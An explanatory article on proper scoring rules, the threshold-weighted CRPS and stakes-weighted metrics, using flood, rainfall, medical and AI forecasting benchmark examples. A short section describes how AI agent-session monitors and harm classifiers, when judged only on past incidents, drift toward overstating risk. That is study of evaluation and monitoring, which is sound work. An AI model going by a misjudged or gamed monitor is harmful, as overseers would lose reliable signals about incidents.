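# Threshold-Weighted Scoring Rules and Stakes-Weighted Metrics in AI Evaluation

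## What does a scoring rule reward, and where can stakes enter it?

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the eventual outcome into a number. Weather services use scoring rules to grade their forecasts, statisticians use them to fit models, and AI researchers use them to rank language models that predict elections, prices and ball games. Most of these scores, and most AI benchmark scores in general, weight every case, threshold and error equally, although some errors do far more harm than others. Threshold-weighted scoring rules and other stakes-weighted metrics give more weight where the consequences are larger. Whether such weights would change which AI system scores best depends first of all on what the ordinary scores already reward.

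The best known of them is the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome over all forecasts. The outcome is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose a river town has 100 days of dangerous weather, each with a true flood risk of 15%, and 15 floods follow. An optimist forecasts 5% every day and a pessimist forecasts 25%. The optimist scores 0.95² on each of the 15 flood days and 0.05² on each of the other 85, for an average of 0.1375. The pessimist scores 0.75² and 0.25² on those days, for the same average.

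Now the mayor has to decide whether to evacuate. An evacuation costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $10 million if the flood comes. The cost ratio (the cost of protecting divided by the loss that protection prevents) is therefore 0.1, and the mayor should evacuate whenever the flood probability exceeds 10%. A mayor who trusts the pessimist evacuates every time and spends $100 million, while one who trusts the optimist never evacuates and loses $150 million. If a flood cost only $5 million, the threshold would rise to 20%, and following the optimist would cost less than following the pessimist, $75 million against $100 million. The tie in the Brier score is fair to both forecasters, but it gives little help to a mayor who knows what a flood costs and has to choose between them.

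The Brier score can even favor the less useful of two forecasts. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) discusses forecasts of 0% and 25% for an event with a 10% chance. The expected Brier score is 0.10 for the 0% forecast and 0.1125 for the 25% forecast, and lower is better, so the forecast that rules the event out scores better. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) found the same pattern in simulated medical models for a condition that 20% of patients have. The simulation was meant to reflect a case like cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes, where a miss is dangerous and the extra surgery relatively benign. The model that understated risk got a better Brier score than the one that overstated it, 0.154 against 0.171, but the overstating model was more useful to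 a doctor who treats at any risk above 5%. A third model, with correct probabilities, beat both on Brier score and on usefulness to that doctor.

### What an honest forecaster gets

That last result is no accident. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and his worry was hedging, meaning that forecasters report something other than what they believe because the metric rewards it. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give them no reason to. (His original formula adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. The version in use here is half of that.)

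Statisticians call the property he wanted propriety. Let S(P, y) be the penalty when the forecast is P and the outcome is y, and let S(P, Q) be the expected penalty for forecasting P when outcomes follow Q. In the notation of Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Under a proper rule, a forecaster who believes Q can't lower the expected penalty by stating something else, and under a strictly proper rule, stating anything else raises it. Some papers reverse the sign and have forecasters maximise a reward, which is equivalent.

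For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let q be the true probability and p the stated one. Then the expected score is

E[(p − Y)²] = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

No forecaster can reduce the term q(1 − q), because it depends only on the event. In the river town it is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. The term (p − q)² measures the forecaster's error and is zero only when p = q. The optimist and the pessimist are both off by 0.10, so it adds 0.01 to each of their expected scores, regardless of the direction of the error. People often misread Brier scores because q(1 − q) differs between events. Even perfect forecasts of fair coin tosses score 0.25, so a Brier score means little unless it is compared with other scores on the same questions.

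A small change to a scoring rule can make it improper. If the penalty is the absolute error instead of its square, the expected penalty becomes q + p(1 − 2q), a straight line in p. A forecaster who believes the flood risk is 15% then does best by saying 0%. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, makes this point about absolute error while introducing the Brier Index, a new headline number for ForecastBench, a leaderboard of AI and human forecasters. The index is one minus the square root of the Brier score, as a percentage. The post calls it strictly proper because the transformation preserves the order of scores. A reader questions this in a comment under the post and seems to be right, because on a single question the index reduces to one minus the absolute error. The leaderboard's order is the same under either number, but propriety depends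 on expected scores, and a transformation that preserves the order of scores need not preserve the order of their expected values.

Accuracy, the usual metric in AI, is proper but not strictly proper. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.6, for which Alice forecasts 0.6 and Bob forecasts 1. Both predict "yes" and are right 60% of the time, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes accuracy as one of a family of elementary scores, one for each decision threshold. Each score registers only which side of its threshold the forecast falls on, and the threshold for accuracy is one half.

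Weighting all those thresholds equally gives the Brier score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) states this result in terms of cost ratios. It explains the tie in the river town. The optimist misleads every user whose cost ratio lies between 5% and 15%, and the pessimist misleads every user between 15% and 25%. The two ranges are equally wide, so they carry equal weight.

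A strictly proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. It does not determine how imperfect forecasters rank against each other, and every real forecaster is imperfect. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, so adding test questions will not resolve the disagreement.

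### The Brier score at every threshold

Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as how high the river will crest. The forecast is then a whole distribution, which a function F describes: F(z) is the probability that the crest is at most z metres. Fix any z and there is an ordinary yes-or-no forecast with a Brier score of its own. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds these scores up over every z:

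CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here y is the observed crest, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the crest was at most z and 0 otherwise. The CRPS can be read as the distance between the forecast and the outcome, in the units of the quantity being forecast. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error. If the river crests at 3.5 metres, someone who forecast 3 metres with certainty scores half a metre. Someone who gave even odds to 3 and 4 metres assigned a probability of one half to the crest being at or below each threshold between them. Their squared error is therefore one quarter across one metre, which gives a score of a quarter of a metre, half the penalty for the certain forecast.

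The integral weights every centimetre equally. If the top of a levee is at 4 metres, it hardly matters whether the water reaches 2.0 or 2.1 metres, yet errors there count as much as errors at the top of the levee. The threshold-weighted CRPS (twCRPS) therefore puts a weight on each z inside the integral.

### Four places for the stakes

Weights can apply to outcomes, decision thresholds, test items or kinds of error. People often intend to weight one of these but end up weighting another.

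A weight on outcomes depends on what happened. For example, someone grading language models on geopolitical questions might count a question ten times if war broke out and once if it did not. Such a weight generally makes a proper score improper, because a forecaster whose grade depends on catastrophes has an incentive to keep predicting them, as Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) warn in *Forecaster's Dilemma*.

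A weight on decision thresholds applies to the probabilities at which a user changes their decision. The market return in Prophet Arena, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, is an example. For each question from a prediction market, the evaluators bet one imaginary dollar on "yes" if the model's probability is above the market price and on "no" otherwise, so the price acts as the threshold. At a price of 60 cents, forecasts of 62% and 95% lead to the same bet and the same return, while a forecast of 58% leads to the opposite bet. The payoff also varies with the price. A winning one-dollar bet returns $10 at a price of 10 cents and about $1.11 at a price of 90 cents.

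Item weights are fixed in advance for a question, a task or a whole dataset. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) scored four Claude models on about 1,500 prediction-market questions that had resolved after mid-2025. The order by Brier score was Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6. An insurer who cares only about the weather would give the 115 weather questions a weight of one and the rest zero, which makes Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 change places. This comparison is weak because Sonnet 4.6 gave usable answers to only 91 of the 115. Honest forecasts still minimize the expected penalty under this kind of weighting, because the insurer picks the weights before anyone knows the outcomes. Each weight therefore multiplies the expected penalty on its question by a constant, and a positive constant does not change which forecast minimizes that penalty.

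A metric can give different weights to different kinds of error, such as missed dangers and false alarms. Machine-learning papers often report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of real cases caught) and weights them equally. A parameter allows other weights, but Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, observe that almost everyone leaves it at 1. In their cancer-detection scenario, where a miss can be fatal and a false alarm leads to a biopsy, F1 was highest for a test that raised fewer false alarms, although the test that missed the fewest cancers was more useful. Anyone who ranks chatbot safety filters by F1 is likewise choosing how much a missed bomb recipe counts relative to a wrongly blocked chemistry question, perhaps without realizing it.

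Threshold weights need a probability forecast, or at least a number compared with a cut-off, so they can't be used on a benchmark that records only pass or fail. Outcome weights are also for forecasting, because the answer to an exam question is already settled when the model responds. Item weights work on any evaluation, including pass/fail benchmarks. Error weights work on pass/fail benchmarks too if the record distinguishes between kinds of failure, such as a wrong answer and an "I don't know", or a deleted database and a badly named variable. Item weights and error weights are therefore the practical options for most AI benchmarks.

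### Equal weights are also weights

Most AI leaderboards report a plain average, which still requires choosing what to weight equally. The first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of language models, gave equal weight to each of six benchmarks. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports that one of the six, the grade-school mathematics set GSM8K, has 1,319 questions, while another, the academic multiple-choice set MMLU, has 14,042. Each GSM8K question therefore counted more than ten times as much as an MMLU question. Weighting every question equally would have made the ranking depend mostly on MMLU, and neither scheme accounts for how serious a wrong answer is.

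Forecasting benchmarks have the same problem with topics. Of the 1,367 events in Prophet Arena's published evaluation, 76% were about sports, because that is what the market it draws on offered. Yang and colleagues report that the performance patterns held with a more balanced mix of topics. Half the questions in Li and colleagues' data fall in a category called "other".

To say how much a change of weights alters a ranking, researchers mostly use Kendall's tau. Take every pair of systems, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (D), and divide the difference by the number of pairs:

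τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Four models from Prophet Arena, all from 2025, show how it goes:

| Model | Brier score | Rank | Average return per dollar | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 1 | 0.943 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 2 | 0.864 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 3 | 0.909 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 4 | 0.883 | 3 |

Four models make six pairs. GPT-5 leads the other three in both rankings, and Claude Sonnet 4 leads Gemini 2.5 Flash in both, so four pairs agree. Grok-4 is ahead of Claude and Gemini on the Brier score but behind them on returns, so two pairs disagree. Tau is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or one third. The insurer's reweighting of the Claude models reversed one of six pairs, which gives a tau of two thirds.

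Tau depends on which systems are compared. Yang and colleagues also list Llama-4-Scout, which came last of the five on both measures, and adding it raises tau from 0.33 to 0.60 without any change among the other four. High values are easier to reach with more systems. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how language models use tools on financial tasks, averages nine metrics, six of which another language model scores, so that model's scores carry 67% of the weight. Cutting that share to half gives a tau of 0.974 over 13 models, meaning that only one pair out of 78 is reversed. Tau also counts every pair equally, as *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so swapping the bottom two systems lowers it as much as swapping the top two.

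The reordering of Grok-4, Claude and Gemini in the table may also be noise, since their confidence intervals on returns overlap. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) found that close differences on several agent leaderboards were often similarly unresolved. In *DashArena* (2026), which ranks eight models on building interactive data dashboards, weighting topics equally swapped two neighbouring models, giving a tau of 0.93. Drawing 25 of its 120 tasks at random, without regard to stakes, changed the ranking more, with an average tau of 0.81. Concentrating weight on a few items has a similar effect because it reduces the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision.

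## Why not grade forecasts only on the disasters?

Grading forecasts only on the disasters is the simplest way to make a score reflect the stakes, but it rewards forecasters for exaggerating the risk. The outcome on those days is always 1, so a higher probability always scores better and the best possible forecast is 100%. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening on any given day. An honest forecaster says 1% every day and an alarmist says 90%. On the days when the disaster happens, the honest forecaster's Brier score (lower is better) is 0.99², or about 0.98, and the alarmist's is 0.1², or 0.01. Over all days, the honest forecaster averages about 0.01 and the alarmist about 0.80.

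Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster has to choose between honesty and a good grade. Public discussion also tends to judge forecasts only on the disasters. An earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, and in 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter after a trial over the lack of a warning. Italy's supreme court upheld the scientists' acquittal in 2015, along with a reduced sentence for the official. Even the best earthquake forecasts give low probabilities, so a good forecast will usually look bad after an earthquake. By contrast, commentators credited economists who predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08 with superior skill. Lerch and colleagues cite two studies that suggest caution about such credit. Philip Tetlock found that the political experts who got the most media attention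 were less accurate, and Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found that economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey who did well on the extreme cases tended to do worse overall.

### Counting disasters more heavily

Keeping every day in the sample but counting the disasters more doesn't solve the problem either. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) showed in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* that multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes the score improper.

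The yes-or-no case is easy to derive. Let p be the probability that the forecaster believes, r the probability that the forecaster reports, w₁ the weight on days when the event happens and w₀ the weight on days when it does not. The expected weighted Brier score is

w₁p(1 − r)² + w₀(1 − p)r².

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives the best report:

r = w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p)).

If the two weights are equal, they cancel and r = p. Otherwise the weights multiply the odds by w₁/w₀. For a forecaster who believes that the chance is 1%, the best reports are:

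| Weight on events | Weight on non-events | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 1 | 9% |
| 100 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 91% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

The last row covers grading only on disasters. Moderate weights also distort moderate probabilities. On the geopolitical questions that count ten times as much if war breaks out, a forecaster who believes the chance of war is 5% gets the best expected score by reporting 34%.

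The same thing happens with a forecast of a quantity. If the forecaster's true belief has density g(y), the best density to report is proportional to w(y)g(y), which shifts probability toward the outcomes the evaluator weights more heavily. Professional statisticians have made this mistake. Gianni Amisano and Raffaella Giacomini proposed a test in 2007 that multiplied a standard score by a weight on the outcome, and Gneiting and Ranjan offered their own method as a replacement for a test that "can be hedged".

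The harm this does depends on who reads the forecast. With weights of 100 and 1, the best report passes 50% when the true probability passes 1 in 101. Someone who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm should raise an alarm at that point, so a system that uses the forecast only to trigger an alarm at 50% would trigger it at the right time. But the mayor of the river town, who evacuates at 10%, would read "50%" as a probability and evacuate every day. Each evacuation would cost $1 million and prevent an expected loss of $100,000.

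### A simulation with a perfect forecaster

Lerch and colleagues tested the dilemma on simulated data for which they knew the best possible forecast. They drew 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a signal and noise, where the noise accounted for two thirds of the variance. The "perfect" forecaster sees the signal and gives the correct distribution around it. The "unconditional" forecaster doesn't see the signal and gives the outcomes' long-run distribution every time, which is vague but correct on average. The "extremist" sees the signal but shifts every forecast up by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes.

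| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | twCRPS, all outcomes, weight above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes, those above 1.64. These outcomes average about 2.06. The signal accounts for only a third of that, or about 0.7, and noise accounts for the rest. The perfect forecaster is therefore about 1.4 too low on average in these cases, while the extremist is only about 1.1 too high. Nobody could have predicted such large noise, but selecting cases by their outcomes penalizes the perfect forecaster for failing to predict it.

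The last column of the table shows the threshold-weighted CRPS over all 10,000 outcomes, with a weight of one on thresholds above 1.64 and zero below. The extremist ranks last again, but the other two score almost the same. A weight that rises gradually around 1.64 separates them somewhat better, with scores of 0.053 and 0.062.

The dilemma also depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When Lerch and colleagues made the signal strong enough, the perfect forecaster ranked first even if graded only on extreme outcomes, because little noise remained. Grading only on disasters is most misleading where outcomes are hard to predict, as with earthquakes and recessions.

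### The same test on the US economy

The same result appeared in real data, though less clearly. Lerch and colleagues compared four models that forecast US economic growth and inflation for 106 quarters, from 1985 to mid-2011. Two models forecast each series from its own past values alone, and the other two modeled growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates together. Each type had a fixed version and a flexible version, whose parameters and volatility could change over time. Over all quarters, the flexible single-series model had the best CRPS for both growth and inflation, both one and four quarters ahead.

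Lerch and colleagues then kept only the extreme quarters, about 10% of the total, in which growth was below 0.1% or inflation above 0.98%. For growth, the fixed single-series model now came first. Its lead over the flexible single-series model, the best over all quarters, was negligible one quarter ahead (0.654 against 0.659) and larger four quarters ahead (0.870 against 0.970). Lerch and colleagues write that the same model was also best for inflation, but in their figures the fixed joint model, which had come last or next to last over all quarters, came first in three of the four inflation comparisons.

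Each extreme group has only about eleven quarters, so some of this reordering could be chance. On the extreme quarters, all four models also appeared to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which is harder to attribute to chance. Forecasters should know more about the current quarter than about a later one, so the selection of quarters is a more plausible explanation than skill at long range.

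Under the threshold-weighted CRPS, which used all 106 quarters, the flexible single-series model came first or tied for first in all eight comparisons. The differences between models were generally less statistically significant than under the ordinary CRPS. In further simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that proper weighted scores were no more reliable than unweighted ones at identifying the better forecast, and at very high thresholds they could be worse. Honest forecasts still score best on average over many samples. But if no outcome in a particular sample exceeds the threshold, the score depends only on how much probability each forecaster put above it, so whoever gave disasters the least probability scores best.

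### Can evaluators select on the forecast instead?

Evaluators can safely group days by forecast, for example to check whether the event happened on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Using forecasts to decide which cases count when comparing forecasters is riskier. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) gives an example from rainfall forecasting. An agency has a cheap automated system, A, and a more expensive system, B, whose forecasters see A's forecast before issuing their own. The agency wants to know whether B is better at forecasting heavy rain, and it scores each system's forecast of expected rainfall by squared error.

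If the agency counts only the hours with at least 20 mm of observed rain, B's forecasters do best by always forecasting the rainfall they would expect if they knew it would reach 20 mm. If it counts the hours when either system forecast at least 20 mm, they can forecast exactly 20 mm whenever they expect that to beat A's forecast, which adds a favorable case to the sample. If it counts only the hours when A forecast at least 20 mm, B's forecasters have no way to hedge, but A's developers can avoid the comparison by keeping every forecast below 20 mm.

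Taggart recommends scoring every hour with a function that emphasizes heavy rain but still makes it optimal to state the true expected value. Lerch and colleagues had seen no obvious way to do this for single-number forecasts. Taggart splits the squared error into one part for rainfall below a threshold and another for rainfall above it. Stating the true expected value is still optimal when either part is used alone.

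### A repair that keeps the outcome weight

It is possible to weight outcomes and keep the score proper. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Focusing on regions of interest in forecast evaluation*, have the evaluator adjust the forecast before scoring it. For the CRPS, this gives the outcome-weighted CRPS:

owCRPS(F, y) = w(y) · CRPS(F_w, y)

Here F_w is the forecast after the evaluator multiplies its probabilities by the weights and rescales them to add up to one. If the weight is one above the top of a levee and zero below, F_w is the forecast of the river's crest *given that* the river overtops the levee. The score is zero on every day when the river stays below the top.

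When scores are simply weighted by outcome, a forecaster does best by secretly making this same adjustment before reporting. If the evaluator makes it openly instead, the forecaster gains nothing by misreporting.

However, the adjusted score no longer depends on how likely the forecaster thought a flood was. Suppose the top of the levee is at 4 metres. One forecaster gives a 1% chance of overtopping and another gives 90%, and both split that chance evenly between crests of 4.5 and 5.5 metres. The river crests at 5 metres. After the adjustment, both forecasts give even odds on 4.5 and 5.5, so both score a quarter of a metre. In the yes-or-no example at the start of this section, the honest forecaster and the alarmist both get a perfect zero, because the probability of the event, given that it happened, is 100% under either forecast.

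A forecaster who gave overtopping no chance cannot be scored, because there is no distribution above the levee to rescale. Weather services often forecast with a few dozen simulations, and for a rare event all of them may well stay below the threshold. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, therefore recommends outcome-weighted scores only when the event is not rare or when every outcome has a positive weight. Giving every outcome a positive weight also restores the lost information, because different forecasts then remain different after the adjustment.

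Holzmann and Klar propose adding a second score for whether the event happens, such as the Brier score, but this score has to apply every day. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) gives a combined formula that includes the Brier term only on days when the outcome stays below the threshold. Taken literally, this formula rewards a forecaster for putting the chance of exceeding the threshold as close to zero as possible. Even with the Brier score applied every day, the combined score ignores how severe a flood the forecaster predicted on days when no flood came. For rare, high-impact weather, Allen and colleagues prefer scores such as the threshold-weighted CRPS, which counts both the chance of a flood and its predicted size every day.

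### When AI evaluations have this problem

An evaluation of an AI system has the forecaster's dilemma if the system reports probabilities and the evaluators select or weight cases by outcome. Suppose a company's monitoring model gives every session of an AI agent a probability of ending in a serious incident. After a year, reviewers take the dozen sessions that went wrong and compare the probabilities that several candidate monitors gave them. A monitor that gives every session a 90% probability will do very well. Even without cheating, a developer who tries many versions and keeps the one with the best score on past incidents will drift toward a monitor that overstates risk. The same problem affects a harm classifier tested only on harmful requests, where flagging everything gives a perfect result, and weather studies that score models only on observed extremes.

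The make-up of a test set can also cause this problem. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful in real use, but half of the test requests are. This has the same effect as giving each harmful request 999 times the weight of a harmless one. By the formula above, the best report for a request with a 1% chance of being harmful in real use is about 91%. A classifier with accurate probabilities for real traffic would seem to greatly underestimate the risk of harm on this test. Evaluators can correct for this by reweighting the two halves to match their real frequencies.

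Item weights fixed before testing, like the insurer's weights on weather questions, are safe as long as they don't depend on the outcomes, because w₁ and w₀ are then equal for each question and cancel in the formula. Many forecasting tests for AI use questions that have already resolved, and an evaluator who knows the answers may give more weight to questions where something terrible happened. Setting the weights from the wording of the questions alone, with the answers hidden, avoids this.

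## How does the threshold-weighted CRPS work?

The threshold-weighted CRPS puts the stakes inside the integral of the ordinary CRPS. Before anyone knows the outcome, the evaluator chooses a weight w(z) of zero or more for every threshold z. The score is then

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F and y have the same meaning as in the CRPS, and w(z) sets how much the Brier score at each threshold counts. If the weight is one everywhere, the score equals the CRPS. James Matheson and Robert Winkler described weighted integrals of this kind in 1976, and Gneiting and Ranjan used them in 2011 to emphasize extremes without creating the forecaster's dilemma. For extremes, the most common weight equals one above a cut-off t and zero below it.

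The weight depends on z and not on the outcome, so the integral covers the same thresholds with the same weights whether or not a disaster happens. Suppose that outcomes really follow the distribution G. The expected Brier score at each threshold splits into two parts, as it did for the river town, so

E[twCRPS(F, Y)] = ∫ w(z) G(z)(1 − G(z)) dz + ∫ w(z) (F(z) − G(z))² dz

The first integral doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is smallest when F = G, so the score is proper for any w.

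### A rainfall forecast scored by hand

Weather services often run a model several times from slightly different starting conditions and treat the runs, called an ensemble, as equally likely. Suppose that four runs predict 10, 20, 40 and 60 mm of rain, and that streets flood above 30 mm. F then rises by a quarter at each of the four values. If 50 mm falls, the scores add up as follows:

| Thresholds | Squared error at each threshold | Added to CRPS | Added to twCRPS |
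|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 mm | 0.25² | 0.625 | 0 |
| 20–30 mm | 0.5² | 2.5 | 0 |
| 30–40 mm | 0.5² | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 40–50 mm | 0.75² | 5.625 | 5.625 |
| 50–60 mm | 0.25² | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Total | | 11.875 | 8.75 |

If only 5 mm falls, the twCRPS is 0.5² × 10 + 0.25² × 20 = 3.75 mm. This is the penalty for a false alarm, since half of the runs predicted a flood. It would be the same for any rainfall up to 30 mm. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) points out that its averages include the cases without an extreme because the score penalizes any probability above the cut-off on those days. The alarmists of the previous section would receive that penalty almost every day.

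There is a second way to calculate the score, which needs no integral:

twCRPS(F, y) = E|v(X) − v(y)| − ½ E|v(X) − v(X′)|

X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and v is any function whose slope is w, so v(b) − v(a) is the total weight between a and b. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022) call v the chaining function in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*. If the weight is one above a cut-off t and zero below it, v(z) can be max(z, t). The evaluator raises every value below t to t and then calculates an ordinary CRPS.

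In the example, the four runs become 30, 30, 40 and 60 mm. If 50 mm falls, their average distance from the outcome is (20 + 20 + 10 + 10)/4 = 15. The average distance between two runs drawn at random, with repeats allowed, is 12.5. The score is 15 − 12.5/2 = 8.75, as before. If 5 mm falls, the outcome also becomes 30, the average distance from it is 10, and the score is 10 − 12.5/2 = 3.75.

In their comparison of weighted scores for high-impact weather, Allen and colleagues also break the twCRPS into parts. Of the 8.75 mm, only 1.25 comes from where the two runs above 30 mm fall relative to the outcome. The other 7.5 is the penalty for giving even odds to staying below 30 mm. Unlike the outcome-weighted CRPS, the twCRPS includes that second part. It also has no jump at the cut-off, so a gauge reading of 29.9 instead of 30.1 mm hardly changes the score.

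### Weights with and without a hard edge

If an evaluator sets the weight to zero below t, the score does not depend on that part of the forecast. In the formula for the expected score, the second integral is zero whenever F equals G at the thresholds with positive weight, even if they differ elsewhere. The score is therefore proper but not strictly proper. With t at 30 mm, an ensemble of 0, 0, 40 and 60 mm gets the same twCRPS as one of 10, 20, 40 and 60 mm, however much rain falls. The forecaster still has to get the chance of exceeding 30 mm right, but has no reason to be careful about how the remaining probability is divided between drizzle and steady rain. That suits a flood office much better than a farmer who uses the same forecast to plan irrigation.

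Giving every threshold some weight restores strict propriety. The next table applies four weights to the example. The smooth weight follows a cumulative normal curve centred on 30 mm with a standard deviation of 10 mm, so it is about 2% at 10 mm, 50% at 30 mm and 98% at 50 mm.

| Weight | Score if 50 mm falls | Score if 5 mm falls | Strictly proper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere (CRPS) | 11.88 | 16.88 | yes |
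| 0 below 30 mm, 1 above | 8.75 | 3.75 | no |
| smooth rise around 30 mm | 8.37 | 4.18 | yes |
| 0.1 below 30 mm, 1 above | 9.06 | 5.06 | yes |

Forecasters can be ranked only on scores in the same column and row, because a different weight changes the scale. Under the plain CRPS, this forecast does worse on the dry day than on the wet one, mostly because it missed how dry the day would be. Under the other three weights, it does worse on the wet day. A smooth weight makes sense where nobody knows exactly how much rain it takes to start causing damage, for instance if some drains overflow at 20 mm and others at 40. The last weight in the table is the simplest way to emphasize the tail while still judging the whole forecast, although a developer may not give much attention to an incentive of one tenth.

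For the smooth weight, Allen gives the chaining function v(z) = (z − μ)Φ(z) + σ²φ(z), where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Using φ as the weight instead emphasizes values near μ, which would suit a road service concerned with temperatures near freezing.

If the weight is confined to a band, such as 30 to 50 mm, the score also depends on how the forecast splits its remaining probability between less than 30 mm and more than 50 mm, because F(z) includes all the probability below z. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (Holzmann and Klar, 2017) shows that a weight covering everything above a cut-off avoids this. The score then depends only on the forecast above the cut-off, and only a forecast that is right everywhere in that region gets the best expected score.

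Evaluators can score several regions separately. If the weight functions add up to one at every threshold, their scores add up to the CRPS, and Taggart uses such splits to show where a forecaster gains or loses. In the example, thresholds below 30 mm contribute 3.125 mm of the 11.875 mm CRPS, and those above contribute 8.75 mm. Allen suggests plotting the average score against the cut-off, which shows performance overall and on extremes in one picture.

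### Censored likelihood, point forecasts and several quantities at once

Economists often prefer the logarithmic score, which is −log f(y), where f is the forecast's density. In 2011 Cees Diks, Valentyn Panchenko and Dick van Dijk proposed a version for regions of interest, the censored likelihood score. For a weight of one above t and zero below, it is

−log f(y) if y > t, and −log F(t) if y ≤ t.

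All outcomes below the cut-off count as a single event, "no flood", and the forecaster is graded on the probability of that event. For a general weight between zero and one, the formula is

−w(y) log f(y) − (1 − w(y)) log(1 − ∫ w(z) f(z) dz).

The weight in the censored likelihood score depends on the outcome, but the score stays proper because its second term penalizes false alarms. That penalty doesn't depend on how severe the predicted flood was. On a dry day, ensembles of 10, 20, 40, 60 mm and 10, 20, 31, 32 mm both receive a penalty of −log 0.5, or 0.69, because each gives a flood even odds. The twCRPS penalizes the first by 3.75 and the second by only 0.31. Censored likelihood also needs a density, which an ensemble has only after smoothing, and the amount of smoothing affects the score. Allen recommends the weighted CRPS for ensembles for that reason.

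Many systems issue one number instead of a distribution. If the number is meant to be the median, the evaluator can simply move forecast and outcome up to the cut-off and take the absolute error. The same trick fails for the mean. In the example, the mean of the four runs is 32.5 mm, but a forecaster graded on squared error after clipping at 30 mm would do best to report the mean of the clipped values, 40 mm. Taggart's threshold-weighted squared error avoids this. For a forecast x, an outcome y and a cut-off a, his formula reduces to four cases:

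| Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| below a | below a | 0 |
| above a | above a | (x − y)² |
| below a | above a | (y − a)² |
| above a | below a | (x − a)² + 2(x − a)(a − y) |

The last term, which clipping would leave out, increases the penalty for a false alarm as the outcome falls further below the cut-off. With it, the expected score is 243.75 for a forecast of 32.5 mm and 300 for 40 mm, so a forecaster gets the better, lower score by honestly reporting the mean of 32.5 mm. Taggart tried the method on two synthetic forecast systems with nearly the same mean squared error. The first had small errors at low values and large errors at high values, while the second had similar errors throughout. With a cut-off of 10, the second system was significantly better above the cut-off and the first was significantly better below it.

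Floods can also result from several moderately wet days in a row. The second form of the twCRPS extends to this case because it requires only a distance between two values. Allen and colleagues apply a chaining function to lists of values, such as rainfall on each of three days, and then use the straight-line distance between the transformed lists. Without the chaining function, this is the energy score, a standard score for forecasts of several quantities. They adapt the variogram score, which measures how well a forecast captures the differences between its components, in the same way. With several quantities, however, a weight no longer determines the chaining function, so the evaluator has to choose one directly. A common choice raises each component that is below its own cut-off to that cut-off.

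### Does the weighting help to find the better forecaster?

Lerch and colleagues doubt that weighting does much to increase statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real difference between two forecasters. The usual test, the Diebold-Mariano test, divides the average difference in scores by its standard error. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that if one of two fully specified distributions is true, the most powerful test of which one compares the probabilities they gave to all the data. That comparison is the difference between their unweighted logarithmic scores, so in that case putting less weight on some of the data can only lose information.

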